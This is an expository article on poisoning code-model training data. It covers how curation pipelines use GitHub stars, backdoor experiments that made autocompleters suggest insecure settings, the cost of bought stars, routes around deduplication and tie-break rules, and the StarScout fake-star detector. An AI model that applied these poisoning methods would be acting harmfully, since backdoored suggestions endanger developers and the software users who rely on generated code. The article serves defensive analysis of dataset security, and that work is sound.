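# Fake Stars, Sybil Repositories and the Manipulation of Quality Filters for Code Training Data

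## How public code becomes training data, and what a poisoner needs

Language models learn to write code from existing code, most of which anyone can download for free. There is too much of it for the people who build training datasets to read, so they choose what to keep using signs of quality that a computer can check, such as how popular a project is, whether a file has a sensible form, and what score another model gives it. But anyone who publishes code can try to manipulate those signs, and some people have reasons to.

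Much of the code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Each project is a repository, which is a folder of files together with a history of recorded changes, called commits. To alter someone else's project, a user can make a fork, which is a copy of the repository under the user's own account. Users can also click a button to give a project a star, either because they like it or because they want to find it again. The public archive used in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) held 331 million repositories and 326 million stars in January 2025, or about one star per repository. A project does not need many stars to stand out. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, found that 600 were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, one of the most popular programming languages.

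### From repository to training file

A curation pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns collected files into a training dataset. Builders vary the order and some leave steps out, but the usual sequence is this:

1. Collection. The builder downloads repositories, or takes them from an archive that somebody else has made.
2. Choice of repositories. The builder drops whole projects, for instance those whose licences forbid reuse. Some builders also apply a popularity filter, which keeps or prefers projects with many stars, forks or downloads.
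3. Deduplication. Programmers copy code all the time, so the same file turns up in many places. Near-duplicate removal finds files that share most of their text and keeps one of them.
4. Rules. A rule-based filter applies a fixed test to a file's form, such as the length of its lines or whether it parses, meaning that it obeys the grammar of its programming language.
5. Learned scoring. A quality classifier, which is itself a trained model, scores how good or instructive a file is, and the builder discards low scores.
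6. Weighting. The builder decides how much each part of the remaining data counts. Training may pass over one part several times and use only a sample of another.

StarCoder2, for example, is an open code model with a published pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced its filters, which remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. The filters don't check whether the code works.

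Schuster and colleagues built a simpler dataset for their own experiments, and it relied more heavily on stars. They took a 2020 archive of GitHub, removed files that did not parse or were very short or very long, and kept the 3,400 repositories with the most stars, using 2,800 of them for training. They took this method from the developers of a completion model that Microsoft had shipped in its Visual Studio editor.

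### Poisoned code and sybil accounts

Poisoned code is code that someone places where a model builder may collect it for training, in order to change what a model learns. Code with an accidental security hole is not poisoned, even if a model later learns the mistake from it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure. Putting poisoned code on a public site is data poisoning, since the poisoner has no access to the model and depends on the builder to collect the code and train on it.

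Many of these attacks aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a certain kind of code. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

All this is easier for someone who controls many accounts that appear to belong to separate people. These are called sybil accounts, after *The Sybil Attack* (2002) by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, who credits Brian Zill with suggesting the name. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share a job with no one in charge. Such networks protect themselves through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine cannot destroy it. That protection fails if the several machines are really one machine under several names.

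Douceur proved that it is very hard to prevent one participant from posing as many. If a network makes each newcomer do some work before admitting it, such as solving a computational puzzle, a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten participants. If the network tests newcomers at different times, one participant can pass as any number of them, because it can reuse the same resources for every test. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either. If admission takes *q* vouchers, an attacker with *q* accepted false identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

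A star is an account's endorsement of a repository. A popularity filter with a threshold of 600 stars accepts any repository that 600 accounts have starred, and Schuster and colleagues pointed out that this makes it vulnerable to sybil accounts. The operator of such accounts can also use them to publish sybil repositories, which are made to look like independent work.

Douceur's result allows for a defense, which is a central authority that certifies identities. GitHub could do part of that job because, as He and colleagues note, it has private information about its users, such as their IP addresses. The builder of a dataset normally has only the public record.

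### What has to go right for the poisoner

For poisoning to succeed, a builder must collect the code, the code must pass every filter, and enough of it must remain in the final mix after weighting. It must then change the model in the way the poisoner wanted.

A little arithmetic shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that a poisoner publishes *N* files, that the builder collects a share *c* of them, that the filters keep a share *s* of those (the survival rate), and that training uses each surviving file *w* times on average. The model then meets poisoned files

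*E* = *N* × *c* × *s* × *w*

times. The attack works if *E* exceeds whatever number the intended behaviour requires. To take invented figures, if a poisoner publishes 5,000 files, the builder collects half, and the filters keep one in ten, then 250 files reach the training set. If the builder also samples only half of that part of the data, the model meets about 125.

The survival rate is only a rough guide because it combines the effects of several filters, and a poisoner can write files with those filters in mind. A popularity filter also accepts or rejects a whole repository, so crossing the threshold can bring in hundreds of files at once. This would be a poisoner's reason for faking a star count.

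### Early attacks on code completion

Early studies of poisoned code models focused on the last condition, whether the poisoned files change the model. They largely assumed that the files would be collected, survive and keep their weight.

Schuster and colleagues attacked two autocompleters, tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other on the design behind Microsoft's tool. They wanted each to suggest an insecure option wherever a programmer had to choose a security setting. They picked a weak encryption mode, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and a setting that makes passwords too easy to guess by brute force. For each insecure choice, they made about 800 files containing it and added them to the training corpus.

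After poisoning, the GPT-2 model always made the weak encryption mode its top suggestion in the test files, which it had never done before. The rate for the obsolete protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the rate for the weak password setting rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. The other model was more resistant. It never made the weak encryption mode its top suggestion, though its rate for the obsolete protocol rose from zero to 39.5%. Both models stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary completions, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the attack.

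In the attack Schuster and colleagues describe, the poisoner adds the files to a repository that the builder already trains on. They discuss buying stars to get a repository chosen, but they did not try it. They concede that a single repository with this much poisoned code might look odd, since only 1.5% of the repositories in their data had more or bigger files, but they say a poisoner could spread the files over several repositories.

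*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses whether poisoned files would survive filtering. A builder could remove insecure files using static analysis, in which a program scans code for known faults without running it. The paper's first attack therefore puts the insecure example in a file's comments and documentation, which these scanners usually ignore. A further version, which gives the paper its name, also leaves out the most suspicious part of the example and trains the model to fill the gap from the surrounding code.

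They then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if at least one of the model's ten suggestions contained the intended flaw. Averaged over four kinds of vulnerability, the attack succeeded on 41.88% of prompts when the insecure code was in plain view, 41.25% when it was hidden in comments, and 20.42% in the version with the missing part. The rates were somewhat lower for a model almost eight times as large.

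A poisoned file has to get past the rest of the pipeline as well as the scanner. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison some of the training data, and they consider this realistic because builders do little to vet public code. Deduplication is the obvious obstacle. The 160 poisoned files were made from only ten originals, with sixteen copies of each. In the two simpler attacks the copies were identical, so even the most basic deduplication would have left ten files, and nobody knows how well the attacks would have worked with ten. The paper argues that an attacker could evade near-duplicate removal by varying the copies, but it tests neither the defence nor the evasion. Zhang and colleagues have since put files from this attack through a published pipeline, but they did not train a model on the result.

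These experiments are also dated because their models were tiny by the standards of 2026. It was natural to hope that scale would solve the problem, since a larger model trains on more clean data and a fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller fraction of the total.

### How many documents it takes

The TrojanPuzzle experiments had already provided some evidence that this hope was misplaced. When the researchers doubled the training set to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the success rate of the gap-filling attack hardly changed, and the rates for the other attacks fell only modestly.

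Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the point on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

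The backdoor was crude, making the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and others, during fine-tuning, to comply with harmful requests. In these experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

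The result weakens the case for relying on dilution as a defence, but its implications for code are less clear. The main experiment used ordinary text, and no experiment taught a model to write insecure programs. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler behaviour would need more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

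Most importantly, they put the documents directly into the training data. In the arithmetic above, 250 is therefore a value for *E*, the number of documents the model is trained on, and only for this one behaviour. It is not the number of files that somebody has to upload to GitHub.

### Why people fake popularity

A builder who finds a repository with suspicious stars cannot conclude that someone is trying to poison a model, because at least two other explanations are likelier.

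One is malware aimed at human users. Most of the fake stars that He and colleagues detected promoted short-lived repositories of this kind. For example, one repository advertised a blockchain application that stole the cryptocurrency of anyone who ran it. The stars were meant to win the trust of the person downloading it. Such code could still end up in a dataset if the dataset's builder copied the repository before GitHub removed it, but the operator would not have intended that.

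People also buy stars for self-promotion. Start-ups buy them because investors treat stars as a sign that a product is viable, and some programmers buy them to look better to employers. The code in these repositories may be ordinary, but in a dataset selected by popularity, an unremarkable project takes the place of a better one.

Some people also poison training data deliberately. Zhang and colleagues found 151 posts about it in the Reddit communities they studied. They describe a web service, Poison Fountain, that feeds faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. They also describe a separate tool that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Uploading is easy, but a new repository with no stars would still have to get past any popularity filter.

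There is no known incident of anyone buying stars to poison training data. He and colleagues list growth hacking, spam, résumé fraud and malware as reported motives, but not poisoning. Schuster and colleagues raise it as something an attacker could do, without giving an example. The concern is therefore inferred from two facts, that people sell stars in bulk and that some builders have chosen repositories by their stars.

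## How published datasets choose repositories

Fake stars can affect a training dataset only if its builder uses star counts. Some builders do, and published examples go back to 2020. Most large open datasets no longer use stars to decide which repositories to include, but they still use them to choose which copy of a duplicated file to keep.

### From star thresholds to tie-breaks

Early datasets required a minimum number of GitHub stars. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released The Pile in 2020 as an open collection of text for training language models, and took its GitHub part from repositories with more than 100 stars. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), the developers of PolyCoder, an open code model, required at least 50. They copied the most popular repositories in 12 programming languages, stopping at about 25,000 per language so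 that the most common languages would not dominate. This gave them 38.9 million files before cleaning.

Both projects treated stars as a sign of quality. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption and found that requiring even five stars made the models worse. The paper came from BigCode, an open collaboration that builds code models and datasets. BigCode's later dataset, The Stack v2 (2024), which supplied the code for StarCoder2, has no minimum star count. It uses stars only when several repositories contain nearly the same file, and keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks.

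Popularity also affected two less obvious parts of StarCoder2's training data. Its builders collected documentation for the most popular software libraries. They also collected GitHub issues, which are public discussions of bugs and requests, and kept those that were short or had at least two participants. One person with two accounts could count as two participants.

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made similar choices for RefineCode, the dataset they used to train their code model. They tested a star threshold and rejected it, but used stars to choose between duplicates.

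The newest large release, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* from 2026, also uses stars to choose between near-duplicates. Its only star threshold applies to forks, which Hugging Face downloaded only if they had at least five stars. Otherwise it took nearly everything it could find. The full collection covers 224 million repositories, and 173 million of them (77%) still have at least one file in the filtered training set. The first three repositories in the dataset's public preview, including a practice navigation bar, have no stars.

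Some recent projects still use thresholds. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained *daVinci-LLM*, a general language model, partly on code they collected from GitHub themselves, skipping any repository with fewer than ten stars. ByteDance's Seed-Coder (2025) relies mainly on a learned scorer to choose code files, but it also trains on commits, which it takes only from repositories that meet minimums for stars, forks, commits and length of activity.

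| Dataset | Year | How popularity enters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, GitHub part | 2020 | More than 100 stars | Stand-in for quality |
| PolyCoder's training data | 2022 | At least 50 stars, up to about 25,000 repositories per language | Stand-in for quality, with a balance between languages |
| SantaCoder's trial | 2023 | At least 5 stars; rejected after testing | Test of stars as a sign of quality |
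| The Stack v2 | 2024 | No minimum; most stars and forks, then latest commit | Choice between near-duplicates |
| RefineCode | 2024 | No minimum; most stars and latest commit | Choice between duplicates |
| Seed-Coder, commit data | 2025 | At least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity | Selection of well-maintained projects |
| daVinci-LLM, own GitHub data | 2026 | At least 10 stars | Evidence that people use the project |
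| The Stack v3 | 2026 | At least 5 stars for forks only; most stars, then most forks | Fewer forks to download; choice between near-duplicates |

*UltraData-Code* (2026) similarly describes existing code datasets as combining language identification, licence and metadata checks, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-duplicate removal. The list does not name popularity, although the metadata checks could include it.

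### What fake stars would change

A hard star threshold admits or rejects a whole repository, and stars beyond the minimum have no effect. A poisoner needs only enough accounts to meet the threshold, however much code they want to include, because one account can star any number of repositories. Under a ten-star rule, the same ten accounts could get one repository admitted or fifty. Qin and colleagues say their rule keeps projects with "demonstrated community adoption", but ten stars show that only if they come from ten different people.

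PolyCoder took at most 25,000 repositories per language. In a language with more eligible projects than that, a repository had to rank among the most popular, so 50 stars might not have been enough. Any repository that got in there on fake stars would also have displaced a genuine one.

Qin and colleagues applied their ten-star threshold to their own collection, which supplied about 187 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. They added 220 billion tokens of real GitHub code from a dataset by the chip maker Nvidia. They describe that dataset's filters for licences, duplicates and low-quality files, but mention no star rule. A poisoner who could not reach ten stars might still have got code into the training data through the Nvidia dataset.

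When stars decide which copy of the code is kept, an altered copy only needs more stars than the original, rather than a fixed number. That might mean tens of thousands for a copy of a famous library, but one star is enough if the original has none. Obscure originals are common; more than 40% of files in the data that Ben Allal and colleagues used had no stars.

The choice of copy also matters only when the copies differ. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact duplicates, and for those the model trains on the same text whichever copy the builder keeps. Near-duplicate removal then took out another 6% of files, and an altered copy could replace an original at this step. The Stack v3 treats two files as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity is at least 0.7, where similarity is the number of short token sequences they share divided by the number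 that appear in either. If both files contain the same number of distinct sequences, nearly 18% of the sequences in each can differ, which is easily enough to include a changed security setting.

Tie-breaking rules also matter because so many repositories have no stars. The Stack v2 breaks ties in favour of the latest commit, which favours someone who copies an old project and then edits it. The Stack v3 compares forks, then licences, and finally prefers the repository created first. That last rule favours the original, but a single fake star would put a copy ahead of an original with no stars, so the tie-break would not apply.

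The Stack v3's five-star rule for forks is easier to avoid because it applies to copies that GitHub labels as forks, and the same code uploaded as a new repository doesn't get that label. A poisoned file that resembles no other file also isn't compared with an original, so it needs no stars under these rules.

A builder could instead use stars as a sampling weight, so that popular repositories appear more often in training. Fake stars would then increase a repository's exposure without having to reach a threshold. If the weight were 1 + log₁₀(1 + *stars*), for example, 99 fake stars would raise the weight of a repository with no stars from 1 to 3. This would triple *w*, the number of times training uses each surviving file in the previous section's arithmetic. The next 99 fake stars would add only about 0.3 to the weight.

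No dataset in the table weights code this way, and StarCoder2's builders did something closer to the reverse. They also trained on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and sampled a smaller share of them from busy repositories to increase variety. If a repository had only one pull request, they kept it with 80% probability. The rate fell steadily to 10% for a repository with 1,000, and they kept about 100 from each larger repository. This limits what a poisoner can do with a single busy repository. It does less against sybil repositories, because about 800 of 1,000 pull requests would remain after sampling if each came from a different repository, compared with 100 if they all came from one.

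Finally, stars can be one input to a broader score, alongside measures such as the number of contributors or the quality of the code. How much a fake star helps then depends on the formula. If the score adds its inputs together, stars can make up for poor code. Under Seed-Coder's rule for commits, stars can't make up for a shortfall elsewhere, because a repository has to meet all four minimums. But someone with sybil accounts could still meet them, since the accounts can fork the repository, its owner can make the commits, and 100 days of activity takes only time.

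The data for such scores is easy to get. BigCode included star, fork and issue counts with the first version of The Stack, in a release called *the stack dedup*. Help Net Security's *GitHub releases an open dataset for multilingual developer content* reports that GitHub published a dataset in 2026 with star and fork counts for more than 40 million repositories. A builder who uses such a release inherits any fake stars in the recorded counts, and they remain in the downloaded copy even if GitHub later removes them from its site.

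### Two experiments on star filtering

Ben Allal and colleagues began with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript code from which they had already removed near-duplicates and badly formed files. They trained a baseline model on all of it, then applied one extra filter at a time and trained a new model on what was left. Every model had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 118 billion tokens.

One filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. It removed 69% of the data by size, far more than any other filter. Raising the threshold to ten stars would have removed only another 5%.

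To measure the effect, the researchers used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The scores in the table are estimates of how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes hidden tests. They also removed one line from a working function and checked whether the model restored it exactly.

| Language | Data, before and after the filter | HumanEval | MBPP | Missing line |
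|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 110 GB → 35.8 GB | 35% → 30% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB → 20.8 GB | 33% → 30% | 64% → 59% | 61% → 57% |
| Python | 75.6 GB → 26.6 GB | 36% → 31% | 67% → 63% | 42% → 37% |

The star-filtered model also did worse on both problem sets in all three languages, both with one attempt and with ten. Each filter had only one training run, so any single difference of a few points could be chance, but it is unlikely that every comparison would go the same way by chance.

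The star-filtered model did beat the baseline at writing short descriptions of Python functions, scoring 18.04 against 17.67 on a scale that measures overlap with a human-written description. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to Python making up a larger share of the filtered data.

The small amount of code left by the star filter may partly explain the losses. All the models trained for the same length of time, so the star-filtered one trained on each remaining file about three times as often as the baseline did. Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the losses, because the model's HumanEval score fell behind early in training, when repetition would have mattered less. A stricter near-duplicate filter, which removed about 20% of the data, slightly improved most of the scores on the programming problems, so the effect of removing data depends on which files are removed.

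Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on their original data and one on files from repositories with at least five stars. They report the scores only as a graph, which shows that the model trained on the original data scored higher. However, the star-filtered model had a lower training loss, meaning it was better at predicting its own training text.

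They suggest that the starred code was of better quality but less varied. Less varied text is easier to predict, which would explain the lower loss, but it prepares a model for fewer kinds of problem. To check this, they used another model to map files by content, and the star filter visibly changed the distribution. They also found a good deal of well-structured, algorithmic code, apparently among the files the filter had removed. They concluded that stars are not the best way to select code.

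Neither experiment fully separates volume from variety. That would require training a third model on a random sample the same size as the starred data. If that model did as badly as the star-filtered one, the loss of volume would be to blame. If it did better, the problem would be the kind of code that filtering by stars selects. Star filtering may also suit the benchmarks poorly, a possibility neither paper examines. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write small, self-contained functions. Such functions may be common in students' exercises and practice projects, which seldom attract stars.

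The results are also limited to small models and a threshold of five stars. They do not show how a 100-star rule would affect a large model, or whether stars would work better as a mild weight. Still, they give dataset builders a reason unrelated to security to drop star thresholds. Dropping them removes one motive for faking stars, but it also means that an attacker no longer needs to fake anything, because an unknown repository can enter on the same terms as a popular one, and the later filters have to do all the screening.

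### Tasks for training coding agents

Coding agents are models that work through a software problem in several steps, reading and editing files and running tests. Their developers train them on tasks as well as on plain code. A typical task consists of a past version of a repository, a description of a bug, and tests that pass once the bug is fixed.

Datasets of coding tasks have often chosen repositories partly by popularity. SWE-bench, a widely used test for coding agents, draws on 12 popular Python repositories. SWE-Gym (2024), a set of training tasks, started from Python repositories with more than 500 stars, more than 500 pull requests and at least 100 contributors. These filters left 358 repositories, and the final 2,438 runnable tasks came from 11 of them.

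SWE-rebench (2025) set no minimum number of stars. It selected Python projects by licence and looked for resolved bug reports with a matching code change and tests. It automated the work of setting up each project so that its tests would run, and collected more than 21,000 tasks. Filtering by popularity is therefore common but not necessary for finding suitable tasks.

To become a source of tasks, a fake project would need not only stars but also a plausible bug report, an accepted fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. One person with several accounts could produce all of these by reporting the bug, fixing it and approving the fix. But the work grows with the number of tasks, whereas each repository has to pass a star threshold only once. There is no known case of anyone doing this to influence an agent's training.

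*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an earlier stage of training, which prepares a model for later work as an agent. Its recipe selects repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same repository. The aim is to show the model how the parts of a project fit together, and the recipe also places each file near the files it imports.

This rule doesn't use stars directly, so buying them would not help a repository pass. But it depends entirely on the code, which the publisher writes, so someone preparing sybil repositories could meet it without any other accounts. The recipe also excludes the well-known projects used in SWE-bench, along with their forks, because a model trained on them might have already seen the answers to the test.

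### What developers disclose

Most of these rules come from the small minority of projects that publish their data or describe it in detail. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that only two of the 50 best-performing models on EvalPlus, an extended version of HumanEval and MBPP, had open training data. Both were versions of StarCoder2.

Qin and colleagues divide the rest into two groups. Developers of closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, offer them only as a service. Developers of open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, let anyone download the trained model but withhold most details of the data and the proportions they mix it in. Huang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of code models lists five open-weight ones, from Meta, Google, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba. None came with a public data-processing pipeline or a reproducible dataset. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute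 this kind of secrecy partly to the commercial value of code models and partly to legal uncertainty about distributing training data.

Some companies' selection methods are at least partly public. The Microsoft completion model whose method Schuster and colleagues copied was trained on the most-starred repositories, and ByteDance has published Seed-Coder's rules for selecting commits. Companies also use open datasets. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains among those that have trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. However, a public dataset may be only part of a model's training data. JetBrains trained its code model Mellum on The Stack v2 and other data that it has not released.

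It remains unknown whether the developers of the leading commercial models use stars to select code, what thresholds they set, and whether they check for fake stars first. The published recipes differ too much from one another to settle this. The Pile, PolyCoder and daVinci-LLM's own collection would have excluded a repository with nine stars for having too few, while The Stack v3 would have accepted it even with none.

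## How far a star count can be trusted

Requiring a repository to have 50 or 100 stars does not protect a dataset, because stars are easy to get without attracting real interest. Anyone can buy 50 for about six dollars, and the best published detector would probably miss a purchase of that size.

### The market for stars

He et al. describe three ways of supplying fake stars. Merchants sell them through their own websites, messaging apps and online marketplaces, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some programmers exchange them on platforms or in chat groups, where members earn rewards for starring one another's repositories. Some projects reward the public directly, as the database project OceanBase did in 2021 when it offered gifts for stars. Its chief technology officer apologised after a controversy. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices. Stars from exchanges and giveaways are probably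 the hardest to detect, because they can come from real people whose accounts have ordinary histories.

In July 2024 He and colleagues found seven merchants selling stars through a Google search. Prices ranged from $0.10 to about $2 per star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars. The merchants promised delivery times from "instant" to a month.

Purchased stars may differ in price partly because some last longer than others. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl et al., 2025) cites a 2023 industry report that priced ordinary stars at €0.08 and "quality" stars at €0.80. GitHub detected and removed the accounts behind the ordinary stars within a month, along with their stars. It was less likely to catch the accounts behind the expensive ones.

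In a field experiment reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) bought 50 stars for each of 25 repositories in May 2023. The stars arrived over a few days, all from accounts about three weeks old. The researchers had also asked acquaintances to star the same repositories, and the median count reached about 70 with both sources combined. When they checked again later, the median had fallen to 22, roughly what would remain if GitHub had removed the purchased stars.

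### What a threshold costs to meet

The table shows the cost of reaching four star counts at the 2024 prices and minimum orders. The highest count, 600 stars, is Schuster and colleagues' figure for the top 5,000 Python projects.

| Stars needed | Cheapest listed merchant | Most expensive listed merchant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.40 | $81 |
| 50 | $6 | $81 |
| 100 | $10 | $162 |
| 600 | $60 | $972 |

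The first row reflects minimum orders, since no listed merchant sold fewer than 20 stars. At $2 per star, the highest price He and colleagues mention, 50 stars would cost $100 and 100 would cost $200.

Suppose a poisoner wants 250 files to reach the training set and the later filters keep one file in ten. The poisoner needs to publish 2,500 files. If they are all in one repository, meeting a 50-star threshold costs $6, or about a quarter of a cent per file. Spreading them over 25 repositories to look less odd would cost $150.

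This is slightly harder because a poisoner doesn't know when a builder will record the star count, so the stars may have to last. At the 2023 prices, 50 ordinary stars cost €4 and might disappear within a month, while 50 quality stars cost €40. The poisoner could also spend the €40 on ten batches of 50 ordinary stars.

A star threshold therefore keeps out people who upload poisoned code without promoting it, but it won't stop anyone willing to buy fake stars for the price of a meal.

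### Forks, downloads and other counts

Requiring other signs of popularity besides stars adds less protection than one might expect. Swierzy and colleagues compared how hard it is for a project's owner to fake each kind of count and found stars and forks among the hardest, because each account can add only one of each. But paid services offer forks too. About 7% of the accounts that He and colleagues linked to fake star campaigns divided nearly all their activity between starring and forking, which suggests that some merchants sell both.

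Commits are much easier to fake. An owner can write a project's history with any dates, and hosting sites display it unaltered. If a dataset builder with a rule like Seed-Coder's uses these dates to measure the 100 days of activity, a poisoner can meet the requirement without waiting.

A script is enough to inflate download counts. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues downloaded each of 4,823 Python packages 100 times, and the median official count rose from about 20 to about 100.

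A builder might instead count how many other packages depend on a project. Swierzy and colleagues found that people had manipulated this measure in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They identified 71,710 apparent sybil packages, about 2% of the public registry. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were in the sybil set. When the researchers also counted indirect dependents, none of the top 1,000 were in it. The motive was money from a scheme that promised income to the maintainers of widely used packages, and nothing suggests that anyone was trying to influence training data.

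### How StarScout looks for fake stars

Hao He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout to search for fake stars across all of GitHub. It analyzes events from July 2019 to December 2024 in GH Archive, a public log of activity such as stars and forks.

Merchants promise to deliver stars quickly, so they must either register new accounts and abandon them or use the same accounts for many customers. StarScout looks for the pattern each approach leaves, then flags the repositories that seem to have benefited.

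The low-activity signature identifies abandoned accounts as those that have starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing, such as forking that repository on the same day. Many real people also sign up, star something and never return, so StarScout ignores stars from these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 such stars.

The lockstep signature identifies accounts that star the same repositories at about the same times. Its definition has four parameters: a minimum number of accounts *n*, a minimum number of repositories *m*, a length of time Δ*t*, and a fraction ρ. A group of accounts *U* and a group of repositories *R* show the signature if

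|*U*| ≥ *n* and |*R*| ≥ *m*,

and if, for every repository *r* in *R*, there is a set of accounts *U*ᵣ within *U* and a starting time *t*ᵣ such that

|*U*ᵣ| ≥ ρ*n*, and every account in *U*ᵣ starred *r* between *t*ᵣ and *t*ᵣ + Δ*t*.

He et al. set *n* = 50, *m* = 10, Δ*t* = 30 days and ρ = 0.5. With these settings, a group must have at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received at least 25 stars from the group within some 30-day period, which can differ between repositories.

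In a smaller example with *n* = 4, *m* = 3 and ρ = 0.5, each of three repositories needs two stars from the group within the same 30 days. The table shows the day each account starred each repository.

| | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 | 40 | – |
| Account B | 5 | – | 90 |
| Account C | – | 44 | 95 |
| Account D | 70 | – | 97 |

X qualifies because of A and B, Y because of A and C, and Z because of B, C and D. The group shows the signature even though no account starred all three repositories. If C had starred Y on day 75 instead, the two stars on Y would have been 35 days apart. Y would then not qualify, and the two remaining repositories would be too few for the signature.

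With the real parameters, a group of exactly 50 accounts must have given its ten repositories at least 250 stars. The average account must have starred at least five of the ten, which would be unlikely if the accounts were unconnected. The formula is weaker for large groups because it requires only 25 accounts per repository, however large the group is. Taken literally, it would cover any ten unrelated repositories that each gained 25 stars in a month, if the group included everyone who starred them. The paper's verbal description is stricter, since it refers to accounts "repeatedly acting together". In practice, much depends on how the tool searches for groups.

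StarScout looks for groups in lockstep using CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used to find fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a seed repository, adjusts the time window step by step, and looks for the largest such group within that window. Checking every possible group among 326 million stars would be impractical, so the algorithm takes shortcuts and can miss some groups. The researchers also divided the data into overlapping six-month periods to make the search manageable.

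Finally, a postprocessing step separates the likely customers from the bystanders. Many famous projects have some fake stars, and He and colleagues infer that merchants' accounts star them to look normal. StarScout therefore keeps a repository only if it meets two conditions:

- In at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these were more than half of its new stars.
- Suspected fake stars make up more than 10% of all its stars.

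He and colleagues describe the repositories that remain as having fake star campaigns.

### What StarScout found

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories before postprocessing, 4.93 million through the lockstep signature and 1.06 million through the low-activity signature. Postprocessing left 18,617 repositories with campaigns, involving 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts. Those repositories averaged about 205 suspected fake stars each, which would cost roughly $20 at the lowest 2024 price.

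Fake star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. They peaked in July 2024, when 3,499 repositories had them, or 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

That share of fakes covers only repositories that were gaining stars quickly at the time, so a builder would not find the same share among all popular repositories. About 84% of the suspicious repositories were active for less than ten days, and by January 2025 only 1,783 of the 18,617 were still online. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*, an analysis of the same log, counts about 547,000 repositories that have received at least 100 stars. Even if all 1,783 had that many, they would be only about 0.3% of the total. The comparison is rough because the log also includes projects that have since been renamed or deleted.

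The collection date therefore matters a great deal. Someone who downloaded newly popular repositories in July 2024 could have picked up many that were gone six months later. But World of Code, a large research archive of public repositories, has copies of only a small portion of the deleted ones. Waiting a few months before accepting a new repository would be an easy precaution, though it would help less against a poisoner whose code gave GitHub no obvious reason to delete it.

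Not all the survivors were malware. He et al. examined a random sample of 299 that had neither reached GitHub's Trending page nor appeared in a package registry. They classed 31% as spam or phishing, 20% as tutorials and demonstrations, 15% as AI projects, and 13% as tools or applications. A dataset builder may well want the tutorials and tools, whose code may be good even though their fake stars make the star count useless as evidence of that.

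### How accurate the detector is

To find out how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a malware network that security researchers had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). All 847 repositories had more than 50 stars, so the test does not show how well StarScout detects smaller purchases. It also does not show how well StarScout would detect stars from exchanges or giveaways.

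Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a given star is fake, so it is harder to say how many of the flagged repositories are innocent. He et al. looked at deletions instead. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories with fake star campaigns had been deleted, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57.07% and 3.54%.

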